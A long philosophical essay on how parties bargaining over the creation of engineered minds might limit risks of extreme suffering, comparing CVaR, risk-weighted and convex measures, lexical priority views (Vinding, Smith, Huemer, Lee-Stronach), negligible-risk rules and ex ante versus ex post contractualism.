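Before launch, the patch plan has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing 1,000 units of suffering. That outcome takes up a tenth of the tail, so the party approves the plan. Once the fault has appeared, the patch has a 10 per cent chance of failing, and failure takes up the whole tail, so the party switches to the restart. It ends up with a plan it had judged five times worse, even though nothing unexpected has happened. The patch has lower expected suffering at both times, with 1 unit against 5 before launch and 100 against 500 afterwards.

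A contract can prevent the switch by binding the builder to the plan chosen before launch. Two parties with a written agreement can keep to a plan more easily than one person with a resolution, but the builder must then use the patch when, by the builder's own measure, it is twice as bad as the restart.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe a stranger case, in which civilisations on two planets have a 70 per cent chance of both becoming utopias and will otherwise both become dystopias. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an empty planet 0. With r(p) = p², the gamble is worth −2, so humanity prefers extinction. It can die out now, or wait for a technology that has an even chance of working and would let it prevent civilisation on the other planet too. Dying out now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, even though waiting only adds a chance to avoid a gamble that the theory rejects. This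 happens because adding the empty planet as a middle outcome reduces the weight on the utopia more than the weight on the dystopia. A measure of S alone avoids this result, because it counts both a utopia and an empty planet as zero, and waiting halves the probability of a dystopia. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that the case shows that wanting to avoid great suffering is different from wanting to avoid great risk.

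### Many risks and a single one

Another argument against giving the worst outcomes extra weight is that independent risks average out. Someone who faces a great many of them will suffer close to the expected total harm, so accepting a sure harm greater than the expected harm to avoid each one will almost certainly make the total worse.

Suppose a safeguard removes all danger from a design but causes every mind a mild discomfort of 0.00005 units. At the 99 per cent level, the CVaR of one mind's risk is 0.0001, which is more than the discomfort, so a party that applies CVaR to each mind separately will install the safeguard. In design A, this would replace about a thousand units of suffering with 50,000. Applying CVaR to the total avoids the mistake, because A's total has a CVaR of only 1,084, well below 50,000.

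In design B, the same safeguard lowers CVaR from 100,000 to 50,000. The averaging argument fails here because all the minds share one fault, so adding more minds only makes the disaster larger. It would take about 100 million independent projects of B's size to bring the typical deviation down to a tenth of the expected total, and the parties will run only one or a few. Minimizing expected suffering would still mean rejecting the safeguard, since the expected total is 50,000 units with it and 1,000 without it, but defenders of that rule have to rely on the independence axiom to justify the choice.

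### Badness that rises faster than suffering

A party can express much the same concern without changing any probabilities by limiting E[g(S)], where g rises more than proportionally with total suffering, S. For example, g could square S, as Armstrong and Brigo's advice implies. B's average of S² is a trillion, the square of a million, so with this measure B counts as much as a million units for certain. The last column shows a one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion units, which has the same expected suffering as A and B.

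| Rule | Design A | Design B | Rarer, larger disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | about 1,018 | about 2,000 | about 2,000 |
| CVaR at 99% | about 1,084 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Badness S^1.2 | about 1,000 | 10,000 | about 32,000 |
| Badness S² | about 1,000 | 1 million | about 32 million |

Only the curves rank the rarer disaster as worse than B, and they also satisfy independence. With squared totals, the patch scores 100,000 and the restart 250,000 once the fault has appeared. Before launch, both scores are a hundred times smaller, but their order is the same, so the plan never changes.

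One objection to squaring totals is that the billionth mind to fall below the floor adds about two billion times as much badness as the first, although both suffer equally. Another is that unrelated suffering can change the ranking of the options. Suppose the builder of B halves the probability of its fault. Squared totals still favour A by a wide margin. But if a billion units of suffering exist elsewhere, beyond anyone's control, adding them to both totals before squaring makes B rank better. *Additive consistency of risk measures and its application to risk-averse routing* (2013) proves that, among rules that combine a curve with rank-based weights, only expected value and the entropic measure keep the same ranking whatever independent amount is added to both options.

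A curve also cannot easily represent steady, moderate caution. Buchak cites a theorem by the economist Rabin about people who maximise expected utility and never value an extra dollar more as they get richer. If such people would refuse, at every level of wealth, a coin toss between losing 100 dollars and gaining 110, they must also refuse one between losing 1,000 dollars and gaining any sum, however large. Squaring the total avoids this result only because the measure becomes almost neutral towards small gambles once the total is large.

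To choose between the two approaches, a party can ask whether a billion units of suffering for certain would be more than a thousand times as bad as a million for certain. If so, it objects to the size of the catastrophe in B, and a curve can represent that objection. If not, but B still seems worse than A, it objects to making the fate of so many minds depend on a single event. A rank-based weight can represent that objection while counting every victim equally. Expected suffering ranks the two designs equally, which is right in one respect, since each mind faces the same danger in both. None of these rules suits a party that prefers B because B will probably have no victims.

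## Suffering that no benefit can outweigh

Expected suffering, CVaR and the curves on total suffering all count one tormented mind as equal to some finite number of minds in milder pain. A party with a lexical view believes that no number of minds in milder pain is as bad as one in torment, and that no number of flourishing minds can make up for it. This view is easy to apply when outcomes are certain, but every design a builder can offer carries some risk of torment, and lexical views have difficulty handling risk.

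### What lexical views claim

One bad is lexically worse than another if some amount of the first is worse than any amount of the second. Vinding (2020), in *Clarifying lexical thresholds*, compares a full day of the most extreme suffering with a mild headache. In one version he describes, suffering is unbearable if it is too intense for the sufferer to consent to, and a single instance of unbearable suffering is worse than any amount of mild, bearable suffering.

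Critics often object with a chain of small steps. Suppose burning at 500°C for a day is worse than any number of days at an uncomfortable 50°C. Ten days at 490°C seem worse than one day at 500°C, and a hundred days at 480°C seem worse still. After 45 such steps the chain reaches 50°C for 10⁴⁵ days. If every step makes things worse, the end of the chain is worse than its beginning, and the lexical claim looks false.

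Vinding replies that it is a mistake to equate the temperatures in the chain with experiences. Someone exposed to 50°C for long enough would end up in a state far worse than discomfort, so the last step may contain extreme suffering too. On the consent version, the boundary depends on the sufferer's state of mind, not on a particular temperature or duration. The boundary doesn't have to be sharp, since suffering can be more or less bearable.

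A critic can rebuild the chain out of experiences, each slightly milder and far more numerous than the last. A defender then has to hold that the trade becomes unacceptable somewhere in a vague range. A moral view can allow this vagueness, but the parties to a contract need a definite count of the minds that have fallen below the threshold t. They would have to set t somewhere inside the vague range, and some minds just above it would be suffering almost as badly as those just below.

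Giving extreme suffering priority over mild suffering also leaves other comparisons open. Vinding (2022) notes in *Lexical priority to extreme suffering* that someone who accepts this priority may give equally strong priority to preventing rights violations or premature death. The bargain also depends on the claim that happiness cannot offset extreme suffering, because the growth-oriented party has flourishing minds to offer.

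A party can reach nearly the same position with finite numbers. Vinding points out that if badness rises steeply enough with intensity, one case of the worst suffering could outweigh all the mild suffering that could physically exist. With the exponent γ set at 10, one mind at a thousand times the threshold depth counts as much as 10³⁰ minds at the threshold. A party that takes this approach can still use a limit on expected suffering, but such a steep curve makes expected suffering more likely to be infinite.

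### Giving up continuity

Expected utility theory rests on a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern. If someone's preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms, each outcome can be assigned a real-valued utility so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Completeness requires the person to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them, and transitivity requires these preferences to form a consistent order. Chance constraints and CVaR violate the third axiom, independence. The fourth, continuity, requires that whenever X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, there is some probability p at which Y is exactly as good as a gamble that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise.

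Continuity makes it possible to turn a ranking into numbers. Let X be a world with a billion flourishing minds, Y an empty world and Z a world with one mind in torment. Suppose a party finds Y exactly as good as a gamble that gives X with probability p = 0.999999 and Z otherwise. If Y scores 0 and X scores 1, Z must score −p/(1 − p), or about minus one million.

A party with a lexical view is not indifferent between the gamble and the empty world at any value of p. It ranks the gamble below the empty world whenever p is less than 1, and above it when p equals 1. Torment then has no finite score, and the theorem no longer shows that a single real number can represent the party's values.

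The party's preferences can still be orderly. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, explains that if the other axioms hold, a list of numbers for each outcome can replace a single utility. The lists are ordered like words in a dictionary, so the second number matters only when the first numbers are equal.

A utilitarian can therefore keep adding up welfare impartially. Suppose each world's score is a pair, with the number of fallen minds first and the total happiness of the others second. Pairs add up as single numbers do, and every mind counts equally, but no increase in happiness can make up for one more fallen mind. Because independence still holds, the utilitarian also avoids the change of plan that CVaR produced in the choice between a patch and a restart.

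A ranking can keep continuity and still place one death below any number of headaches if each further headache matters less than the one before. In Smith's example, one headache scores −1, two score −1½, three score −1¾ and so on, so no number of headaches ever reaches −2, the score for a death. His main objection is that this places different values on different people's wellbeing. The scoring also protects little against risk, because a 40 per cent chance of a death scores −0.8, which is better than one certain headache. Giving death a lower score reduces the risk of death that avoiding a headache can justify, but never to zero.

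### Infinite badness and lists of numbers

The crudest way to represent a lexical view is to give the worst outcome a utility of minus infinity. Smith illustrates the problem with a doctor who has three drugs for a fatal disease. Each drug cures it but may itself kill the patient, with a probability of 20 per cent for the first drug, 1 per cent for the second and one in ten million for the third. The doctor should obviously choose the third. But if death has a utility of minus infinity, any drug with a positive probability of causing it has an expected utility of minus infinity. The three drugs therefore tie, and a rule that permits every option tied for best permits all of them. Designs A, B and C would likewise tie with a design that is certain to torment every mind.

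Lists of numbers solve this problem. In *Moral priorities under risk*, Lee-Stronach (2017) defends lexical priority using tools from decision theory that he considers overlooked, and Smith credits him with using lists this way. If a death scores (−1, 0) and a headache (0, −1), we find an option's expected score by averaging each position separately. The drugs then score (−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and (−0.0000001, 0), and the doctor must choose the third.

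But a list still gives absolute priority to avoiding even the slightest risk of the worse harm. In another of Smith's examples, driving to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend's headache carries a one-in-ten-million chance of killing somebody on the way. The drive scores (−0.0000001, 0) and leaving the friend with the headache scores (0, −1), so the drive is wrong, and it would still be wrong if it could cure a billion headaches.

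In a bargain over minds, the number of flourishing minds would hardly ever affect the ranking, because two designs almost never carry exactly the same risk. If one design had an expected number of minds below the welfare floor that was 10⁻³⁰ lower than another's, it would rank higher even if the other had a trillion more flourishing minds.

### When permitted risks add up to a forbidden one

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways in which a lexical view could treat an act with probability p of the worst outcome:

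- Any positive p forbids the act. But almost every act has some chance of leading to almost anything. If breaking a promise is always wrong, every act is wrong, because it might break a promise that the person has forgotten.
- Only certainty forbids the act. The priority then has no practical effect, because nobody is ever completely certain. A builder could run a design with a 99.9 per cent chance of torment if the benefits were large enough.
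- A probability above some cut-off ε forbids the act, and below ε large enough benefits can justify it.

The first option is worse than a ban on building minds. If others might build dangerous minds anyway, refusing to build also carries some risk, so the rule forbids refusing too.

The third option can permit two acts separately but forbid them together, although it looks the most reasonable. Suppose ε is 1 per cent and a developer has two independent projects, each with a 0.6 per cent chance of producing at least one fallen mind. Large enough benefits can justify either project alone. The chance that at least one of them produces a fallen mind is 1 − 0.994², or about 1.2 per cent, which is above ε, so no benefit can justify running both.

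The same thing can happen over time. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, imagines a society that can secure its future happiness by running a small risk every week that a child will live in torture. If the risk is 0.1 per cent a week, the total risk is just under 1 per cent after ten weeks and passes 1 per cent in the eleventh.

Huemer thinks this violates a plausible principle: if each of two acts is right whether or not one does the other, it is right to do both. A bomb disposal expert might be able to defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but set it off by cutting both. The principle doesn't apply to her choice, because cutting one wire is right only if she leaves the other alone. But the two projects don't affect each other.

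The cut-off causes the opposite problem for safeguards. Suppose two safeguards would each remove 0.6 percentage points of risk. If only a reduction of more than 1 point has absolute priority, a large enough benefit elsewhere can justify leaving out either safeguard when the builder considers it separately. But together they remove 1.2 points, so no benefit can justify leaving out both. In Huemer's example, a donor can support two struggling artists or give the money to the poor, and each artist's chance of producing a masterpiece is slightly below the cut-off.

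He notes that others had made similar arguments, including Frank Jackson and Michael Smith in 2006. They used the case of a skier who threatens several people's lives, perhaps unintentionally.

### Counting a whole series or each individual

One reply to Huemer is to apply the cut-off to everything a person does over time, so that running the first project uses up part of the allowance for the second. Huemer objects that this would rule out almost any system of criminal justice. Suppose it is always wrong to knowingly punish the innocent, the cut-off ε is 1 per cent, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of that, or one in 100,000. After a million such convictions, the courts will have punished about ten innocent people, and the chance that they have punished at least one is above 99.99 per cent.

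It is also unclear whose risks to count. If a jury has to include the risks that all other juries have taken, its standard of proof rises with every trial anywhere. If each jury counts only its own risks, one might need a 95 per cent probability of guilt to convict while another needs 99 per cent because last month it convicted a defendant whose guilt was doubtful.

These objections are weaker against a contract. The parties can give each developer a fixed share of one allowance, and there is nothing strange about requiring a developer to stop once it has used up its share. Huemer's point about scale still applies, because a fixed allowance, like an any-mind limit, gets harder to meet as the population grows.

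Another reply is to apply the cut-off to each individual. A court system may be almost certain to punish somebody innocent every year, while exposing each citizen to only a tiny risk. Huemer answers with a soldier in a just war who can end it in three ways, each of which would save many more lives than it costs. The rule forbids imposing more than a 10 per cent risk of wrongful death on anyone:

| Tactic | Chance that innocent people die | Number of innocent people at risk of being killed together | Verdict of the rule |
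|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a civilian | 10.1% | 1 | forbidden |
| Bomb a building whose occupants may all be civilians | 10% | 500 | may be allowed |
| Destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random | 100% | 1 million | may be allowed |

The third tactic is certain to kill a million innocent people, but each of the ten million inhabitants faces only a 10 per cent risk. Similarly, a 10 per cent limit on each mind's risk would allow a builder to torment a tenth of all minds with certainty, provided the builder chose them by a fair lottery.

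A party with a duty-based view might forbid only intentional harm. People usually know their own intentions, so even a rule that allowed no risk of such harm would still permit many actions. Huemer objects that someone may intend to harm a person without knowing whether that person is innocent, and would then still have to decide what probability of innocence is acceptable. Similarly, a company might deliberately put a program into a state that would be torment if the program were conscious, and it would have to decide what probability of consciousness makes this wrong. A ban on intended torment would also not cover the accidental faults in designs A, B and C.

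Lee-Stronach proves that the difficulty extends beyond cut-offs on probability. It arises for any rule that classifies every act as permitted or forbidden based only on that act's possible outcomes and their probabilities, and that allows some risks but absolutely forbids others. Such a rule must set a fixed limit on some feature of those outcomes, such as the probability, expectation or variance of a violation. Several permitted acts can then add up to a prospect that the rule forbids. For example, if expected suffering is capped at 1,000 units, two projects with 600 expected units each are acceptable separately but not together.

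His result doesn't cover rules that compare an act with its alternatives. Such a rule could absolutely forbid any act that fails to minimise the most serious wrongs, and he argues that some absolutist views handle risk adequately. A party that always chooses the lowest expected number of fallen minds has no cut-off below which small risks are permitted. If it makes the best choice in each of two independent decisions, the two choices together are also best, because expectations add.

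### Ignoring negligible risks

A rule that always minimises risk still forbids the drive to the pharmacy. Lee-Stronach and Smith both respond by letting a person ignore small enough risks. In Smith's first version, one lists the possible outcomes of each act, removes those with a probability below a cut-off, and scales up the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1. One then calculates the expected lists as before. If the cut-off is one in five million, the fatal accident is removed from the calculation. The drive then scores (0, 0), which is better than the headache's (0, −1), so it is permissible. Smith claims only that people may ignore such risks, not that they must.

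This procedure depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Smith imagines a pile of ten million identical pills. Most are painkillers, but some are poisoned, and someone must decide whether to give a friend with a headache a pill at random. With the same cut-off of one in five million, the verdicts are:

| Poisoned pills | How the outcomes are divided | Probability of each poisoning outcome | Verdict |
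|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one poisoning outcome | one in ten million | permitted |
| 10 | one poisoning outcome | one in a million | forbidden |
| 10 | a separate outcome for each poisoned pill | one in ten million | permitted |
| 10 | a separate outcome for every pill in the pile | one in ten million | none, because no outcomes remain |

Grouping only equally bad outcomes can make the rule permit a more dangerous choice while forbidding a safer one. Suppose the first poisoned pill would kill one person, the second two people, and so on up to ten. These outcomes differ in badness, so each counts separately and falls below the cut-off. The rule therefore permits handing over a pill from this pile, but forbids handing over one from the original pile, whose ten poisoned pills threaten fewer lives.

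A builder could exploit this. Suppose ten training errors could each cause design B's common fault, each with a probability of one in ten million. If the builder lists them as a single fault, its probability is one in a million, which exceeds the cut-off. If the builder lists them separately, each falls below the cut-off and is ignored. The builder could also divide the outcomes by time. In another of Smith's examples, someone who spends an hour in a quarantine ward without protection has an 80 per cent chance of infection, but only about a 0.02 per cent chance in any given second.

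An any-mind limit avoids this trick because it applies to the total probability that a mind falls below the floor, for any reason and at any time. A contract that sets a negligible risk has to define that risk as a total too.

Lee-Stronach's remedy, as Smith describes it, is to ignore an outcome only if it is very unlikely compared with the most likely outcome of the same act. At least one outcome then always remains in the calculation, but the result still depends on how outcomes are divided. If all the painkillers count as one outcome and each of the ten poisoned pills as a separate one, the poisonings are negligible by comparison. If every pill counts separately, all outcomes are equally likely and none is negligible.

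New evidence can also turn a negligible risk into a serious one. In one of Smith's examples, three outcomes have probabilities of 99 per cent, 0.99 per cent and 0.01 per cent, and the cut-off is 0.1 per cent, so the third is negligible. If the first outcome is ruled out, the probability of the third rises to 1 per cent and it is no longer negligible. Suppose the third outcome is torment and the first is that a design has no fault. A builder could then ignore the risk of torment until evidence of a fault appeared, perhaps after a billion minds were running. Smith regards the change in verdict as a reasonable response to evidence, and he keeps the ignored outcomes in his model so that they can count again if their probabilities rise.

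### Abnormal outcomes instead of improbable ones

Smith proposes judging whether a risk is negligible by how abnormal the outcome would be, measured by how much explanation it would need. A fatal crash on a short trip, with a sober driver and a well-maintained car, would need a special explanation, such as a loss of consciousness or tampered brakes. Handing someone the only poisoned pill in a pile of a billion would not, because any pill in the pile was as normal a choice as any other. One may therefore ignore the risk of the crash but not the risk of the poisoned pill.

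Each outcome has a degree of abnormality, which is 0 for the most normal outcomes and rises in whole numbers. The main rule is

ab(X or Y) = the smaller of ab(X) and ab(Y).

To explain that one of two things happened, it is enough to explain whichever is easier to explain. So when an outcome is split into parts, at least one part is no more abnormal than the whole, even though every part may be less probable. The calculation ignores outcomes above a chosen degree of abnormality and weights the rest by their probabilities, scaled up as before. Every act has at least one possible outcome with a degree of 0, so at least one outcome always remains. Dividing outcomes more finely can still change the verdict at first, but Smith proves that there is always a point beyond which it no longer does.

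Many people would refuse a gamble that offers 10 dollars but carries any chance of death, yet would cross a street to pick up a 10-dollar note. Defenders of the continuity axiom commonly conclude that people do accept tiny risks of death for small gains. Smith replies that the two choices differ, because being run over would be abnormal and losing the gamble would not.

That reply is less convincing from the victim's point of view. Death is just as bad, and may be just as likely, whether or not it needs an explanation. Smith also admits that an outcome can be abnormal and still highly probable, so his rule could permit people to ignore a likely disaster. He finds that possibility troubling and suggests a stricter cut-off when the stakes are high, but leaves a full treatment for later.

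For a welfare floor, his rule might ignore the wrong risks. In design A, random falls are part of how the population normally works, so the rule would not let anyone ignore them. The common fault in B and C might need a special explanation, such as an error that passed every test, and a builder would argue that this makes it negligible. The other party could answer that copying routinely spreads errors, so such a fault would be no surprise. The rule gives them no measurement to settle this dispute about a risk to a billion minds.

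### Ranking options by expected extreme suffering

Vinding accepts lexical priority and proposes expected value as the main guide to applying it. A small risk of extreme suffering then counts in proportion to its probability and the number of beings it affects.

He uses this to answer the objection that lexical views would have people ignore all mild suffering. An observer cannot be sure who is suffering only mildly. A severely depressed person may look well, and a patient who wakes up in agony during surgery may look unconscious. The uncertainty is greater for animals, and greater still for new forms of sentience. In a large group of beings who seem only slightly uncomfortable, the expected amount of extreme suffering may therefore be considerable.

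Vinding's main example is a choice between two groups of animals or other beings. One group has a billion small beings with a 10 per cent chance of being able to suffer in the lexically bad way. The other has a million slightly larger beings with a 51 per cent chance. Beings in both groups live equally long and experience their worst states equally often.

| Group helped | Chance that they can suffer that badly | Expected number who can |
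|---|---|---|
| 1 billion small beings | 10% | 100 million |
| 1 million larger beings | 51% | 510,000 |

Helping the small beings has nearly 200 times the expected value of helping the larger ones. Someone who rounded the probabilities to 0 and 100 per cent would help the larger ones instead.

Someone who wanted to minimise the probability that any extreme suffering remains would also help the larger beings. If each percentage concerns the whole group, so that either all its members can suffer that badly or none can, helping the small beings leaves a 51 per cent chance of extreme suffering among the larger ones, while helping the larger beings leaves only a 10 per cent chance among the small ones. A lexical view alone doesn't decide between these aims, because it ranks extreme suffering above everything else but doesn't settle how to compare different amounts of it.

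When probability estimates may be badly wrong, Vinding suggests supplementing expected value with rules of thumb that are less sensitive to such errors. This matters for engineered minds because tiny, poorly supported probabilities can dominate the expected number of fallen minds, just as they can dominate expected suffering.

### What each version asks of a floor

A lexical party can minimise the probability that any mind falls, minimise the expected number of fallen minds, or tolerate a risk up to ε. The three designs rank differently under each:

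| Version of the view | Quantity | Result for the three designs |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise the probability | P(K ≥ 1) | B and C tie, and both beat A |
| Minimise the expected number | E[K] | all three tie at 1,000 |
| Tolerate a risk of one in a million | P(K ≥ 1) ≤ ε | B and C pass, A fails |

None of these versions measures the depth of suffering, so none distinguishes B from C. A party that considers C's deeper suffering lexically worse can list two kinds of fall separately, counting minds in torment first and minds at threshold depth second. A and B then score (0, −1,000) and C scores (−1,000, 0), so C ranks last whatever benefits it brings.

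Minimising the probability that any mind falls favours designs in which minds fail together, as an any-mind limit does. Compared with design A, a party with this aim would even prefer a 99 per cent chance that a billion minds fall and a 1 per cent chance that none does. This would raise the expected number of fallen minds from 1,000 to 990 million.

Minimising the expected number avoids this result, but it sets no level at which the party would be satisfied. If creating no minds were a real option and carried no risk, the party would choose it over any design. If others will build minds anyway, the expected number of fallen minds without an agreement might be a million. The party should then welcome a deal that reduces the number to 1,000, but it would still give up any benefit to reduce it further. A fixed cap can record the result of such a bargain, but the party wouldn't consider the remaining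 risk harmless.

Tolerating a risk of up to ε sets a numerical limit and leaves room for benefits to matter. The parties must set ε once for the whole population, the whole period and all causes combined. Otherwise, a builder can divide the risk into parts that each fall below ε. Even with a single limit, a party that ignores everything below ε has no reason to prefer B to C. But a party that treats ignoring small risks as optional, as Smith suggests, can accept ε as the limit and still ask for the design with the fewest expected cases of torment among those that meet it.

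## Risks imposed on one mind for the benefit of others

Some suffering-focused parties would object to a design even if they accepted its risk figures. Suppose two designs each give every mind a one-in-a-million chance of torment. In one, each mind agreed to the risk to get something it wanted. In the other, a company imposed the risk on the minds to increase its profits. Every limit discussed so far treats the two designs alike, although many people would judge them very differently.

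### Pure benefits

Knutsson bases his 2025 analysis on differences of this kind. He draws on the ethics of risk, including the work of the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, rather than applying a general theory such as utilitarianism. Hansson holds that people have a right not to be put at risk by others. Strong enough reasons can override the right, but whoever imposes a risk must justify it to each person exposed. Knutsson does not rely on rights, but he keeps the demand for a justification. He thinks greater benefits to others are not enough to justify exposing someone to a risk of extreme ill-being without their consent.

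A risk is harder to justify when the harm would be great, when the individual at risk has not consented, when somebody else would get the benefit, or when the person who decides gains while someone else bears the risk. All four conditions hold when someone secretly risks a stranger's life to make a fortune, but only the first holds when an old hermit risks drowning by swimming for pleasure.

Knutsson, crediting Seana Shiffrin among others, also distinguishes pure benefits, which do not reduce anything bad, from benefits that do. Someone driving an injured stranger to hospital can justifiably go a little faster than usual to spare the stranger chronic pain, even at slight extra risk to pedestrians. Imposing the same risk only to make somebody's pleasure more intense would be hard to defend. Pure benefits may be rarer than they seem, since even entertainment often relieves boredom. But the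 happiness of a newly created mind is a good candidate for a pure benefit, because nobody was missing it before the mind existed.

On this view, a growth-oriented party that builds minds only so that more of them can flourish therefore has a weaker case than one that builds them to cure diseases. The growth-oriented party can reply that the absence of a billion happy lives is a great loss. Knutsson disagrees, arguing that a lifeless planet is not a disaster and that leaving it lifeless puts nobody at risk. He also suggests, though his argument doesn't rely on it, that deciding not to create someone may not count as imposing risks on others, even if that person would have prevented some harm.

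He concludes that measures to prevent extinction or create positive value should generally be limited to those that also reduce, or at least don't increase, the risk of severe ill-being on a large scale. This condition compares a plan with what would happen otherwise, so no fixed ε can express it. If nobody else would build minds, design A fails because it adds about a thousand fallen minds, and it would fail even if the risk were a million times smaller. If others would build far more dangerous minds, and the bargain replaces theirs with design A, the bargain can pass. The minds that fall in design A might then be ones that would never have existed otherwise, so the bargain still puts some minds at risk for the sake of others. But those others escape torment, so the case is more like the drive to hospital than like one where they only gain a pure benefit.

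### Whether a good life can compensate for the risk

A builder can answer that the mind at risk also stands to gain. In design A, each mind has a one-in-a-million chance of ever falling below the threshold, and if life above the threshold is good, that same mind gets the benefit.

Philosophers have debated a similar argument about having children. Rivka Weinberg's 2016 book treats procreation as a risk that parents impose on a child for their own benefit. Jensen's review, also titled *The Risk of a Lifetime*, sets out Weinberg's two conditions for imposing that risk. Parents must want to raise, love and nurture the child. It must also not be irrational for them to accept the same risk as a condition of their own birth, in exchange for permission to impose it on their children.

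Shiffrin objects that the child never consented. Weinberg replies that children cannot consent, and that we can assume they would have consented. She answers the objection that life is bad, or likely to be, by arguing that people tend to affirm their own lives and that nobody can show objectively that life is bad.

Her reply fits most of the minds in design A. If they are like most people, nearly all of them will be glad to exist, and a one-in-a-million risk of a lifetime below the threshold is surely lower than the risk of terrible suffering that human parents accept for a child. But the thousand or so minds that do live below the threshold may not be glad to exist, and the others cannot consent for them. A builder could also train minds to say that they welcome their lives, so their approval would be weaker evidence than a human's.

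Weinberg's conditions are also harder for a builder to meet than for a parent. A company that creates a billion minds because it wants a large population does not intend to love and nurture each one. Under the second condition, a mind accepts the risk in exchange for permission to procreate, but that permission is useless to a mind that cannot or does not want to create others. The conditions also set no numerical limit on the risk. Jensen notes that Weinberg rules out having children who may inherit certain severe diseases, but does not explain why a 25 per cent chance would be too high and a 5 per cent chance acceptable.

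Knutsson has a more basic objection to the idea of compensation. Two very different long-term futures would probably contain different individuals, so the victims of the bad future would probably not be the ones whose happy lives in the good future were supposed to justify the risk.

Whether this applies to a design depends on how the fault arises. If a faulty update reaches minds that are already running, each victim had good prospects of its own. If an error in training shapes the minds from the start, the tormented minds may not be the same ones that would have flourished without it.

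The second case is also a problem for the per-mind limit, which has to apply to each mind's risk given that it exists. A mind that exists only if the error occurs is certain to fall below the floor, so no ε below 1 permits the design. The parties can avoid this by applying the limit to a place in the population, such as "the mind with serial number 17", whoever that turns out to be, but the builder can then no longer claim to have given each individual good prospects.

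### Judging before and after the outcome

Even when each mind has good prospects, the parties can judge a design either by those prospects or by how the worst-off mind actually fares. Contractualists disagree about which to use. They hold that an action is right only if it can be justified to each person affected. They compare the strongest individual complaints and do not add up many weak ones, so they would save one person from death before sparing any number of people a headache.

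Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, describes and criticises Johann Frick's case for judging by prospects. In Frick's main example, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines:

| Vaccine | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | every child survives with one paralysed leg |
| 2 | each child independently has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death |
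| 3 | 999,000 children stay healthy and 1,000 children, known by name, die |

Suppose full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. For each child, vaccine 2 has an expected value of 9.99, so anyone who cared only about that child would choose it over vaccine 1. Frick concludes that vaccine 2 is right, because the doctors can tell every child, including those who die, that they made the best choice for that child at the time. They cannot say this to the thousand doomed children under vaccine 3. Someone who judges by outcomes also rejects vaccine 2, because some child will almost certainly die and will have a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg.

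Rüger thinks contractualists should reject Frick's argument, though he finds it tempting. He imagines that doctors have tested the children and know that vaccine 3 will fail for exactly 1,000 of them, but a computer breakdown has erased their names. Each child's chance of death is again 0.1 per cent as far as anyone knows, so Frick's view now permits the vaccine, although the same children would still die.

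In another of Rüger's cases, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. You must let him either shoot at one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, whose heavy glass will stop the bullets but shatter and disfigure the hostages, lowering their wellbeing from 10 to 9.5. Under contractualism, if you can see who is in the ordinary box, you should save that person. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected wellbeing of about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the one box and 9.52 if he shoots at the 25. On Frick's view, you should then let one person die to spare the others a much smaller harm. Rüger sees no reason why it should matter whether the boxes are opaque, and recommends an amended version of judging by outcomes.

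A builder could exploit the same weakness. Suppose 1,000 of a billion minds have a defect that will certainly make them fall below the floor, and nobody knows which ones. Each mind's risk is one in a million, which meets a per-mind limit set at that level. If the builder identifies the defective minds, their risk becomes 100 per cent and the design breaks the limit, so the builder again has a reason not to look. Frick accepts that doctors may use a vaccine without an identifying test if the test would be very expensive. A contract that follows his view therefore has to specify how much the builder must spend on identifying defective minds.

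*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints only by objective risk, not by ignorance. Under design B, if the common fault is already in the code, every mind is objectively certain to fall below the floor, so each has a full-strength complaint. The one-in-a-million figure describes only what the builder knows. But the builder cannot calculate the objective risk in advance, so this version is easier to use for assigning blame than for setting a limit. Rüger doubts that objective probabilities exist.

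The earlier safeguard, which removes all danger but causes every mind 0.00005 units of discomfort, lets us compare the two kinds of judgement for designs A and B. Judging by outcomes requires a rule for disasters that will probably never happen. One possible rule is to multiply the strength of a victim's complaint by the probability that there will be any victim.

| How to judge | Strongest complaint in A without the safeguard | Strongest complaint in B without the safeguard | Use the safeguard? |
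|---|---|---|---|
| By each mind's prospects | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | in neither |
| By the worst-off mind's outcome | almost 1 | 0.000001 | only in A |

Judged by outcomes in this way, A is harder to justify than B because A is almost certain to have a victim. B's disaster would have a billion victims, but this makes no difference because contractualists do not add up complaints. A party that minimises CVaR at 99 per cent would do the reverse and use the safeguard only in B.

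According to *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, judging by prospects also cannot explain why the victims of a permissible but risky practice are owed compensation. A suffering-focused party that adopts a per-mind limit on these grounds should therefore ask for a separate duty to rescue minds that fall below the floor.

### Equal risks and catastrophes

A party concerned with individuals may also want all minds to share the danger equally. In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), Ralph Keeney proved that this preference conflicts with wanting to avoid catastrophes.

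In an example from Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk*, Ann is certain to die under one option, while under the other Ann and Bob each have an independent 50 per cent chance of dying. Both options have one expected death. The second is fairer, but it carries a 25 per cent chance that both die. Someone who judges outcomes only by the number of deaths, and still prefers the second option, must prefer an uncertain number of deaths to exactly one. Keeney shows that any measure that depends only on the number of deaths and favours equal risks has this implication. Someone averse to catastrophe would instead prefer the certain single death.

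A later note in the same journal, *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, compared the certain death of one person, not yet identified, with an independent 1/N risk of death for each of N people. When N is large, the independent risks give about a 37 per cent chance of no deaths and a 26 per cent chance of two or more. Most respondents showed aversion to catastrophe.

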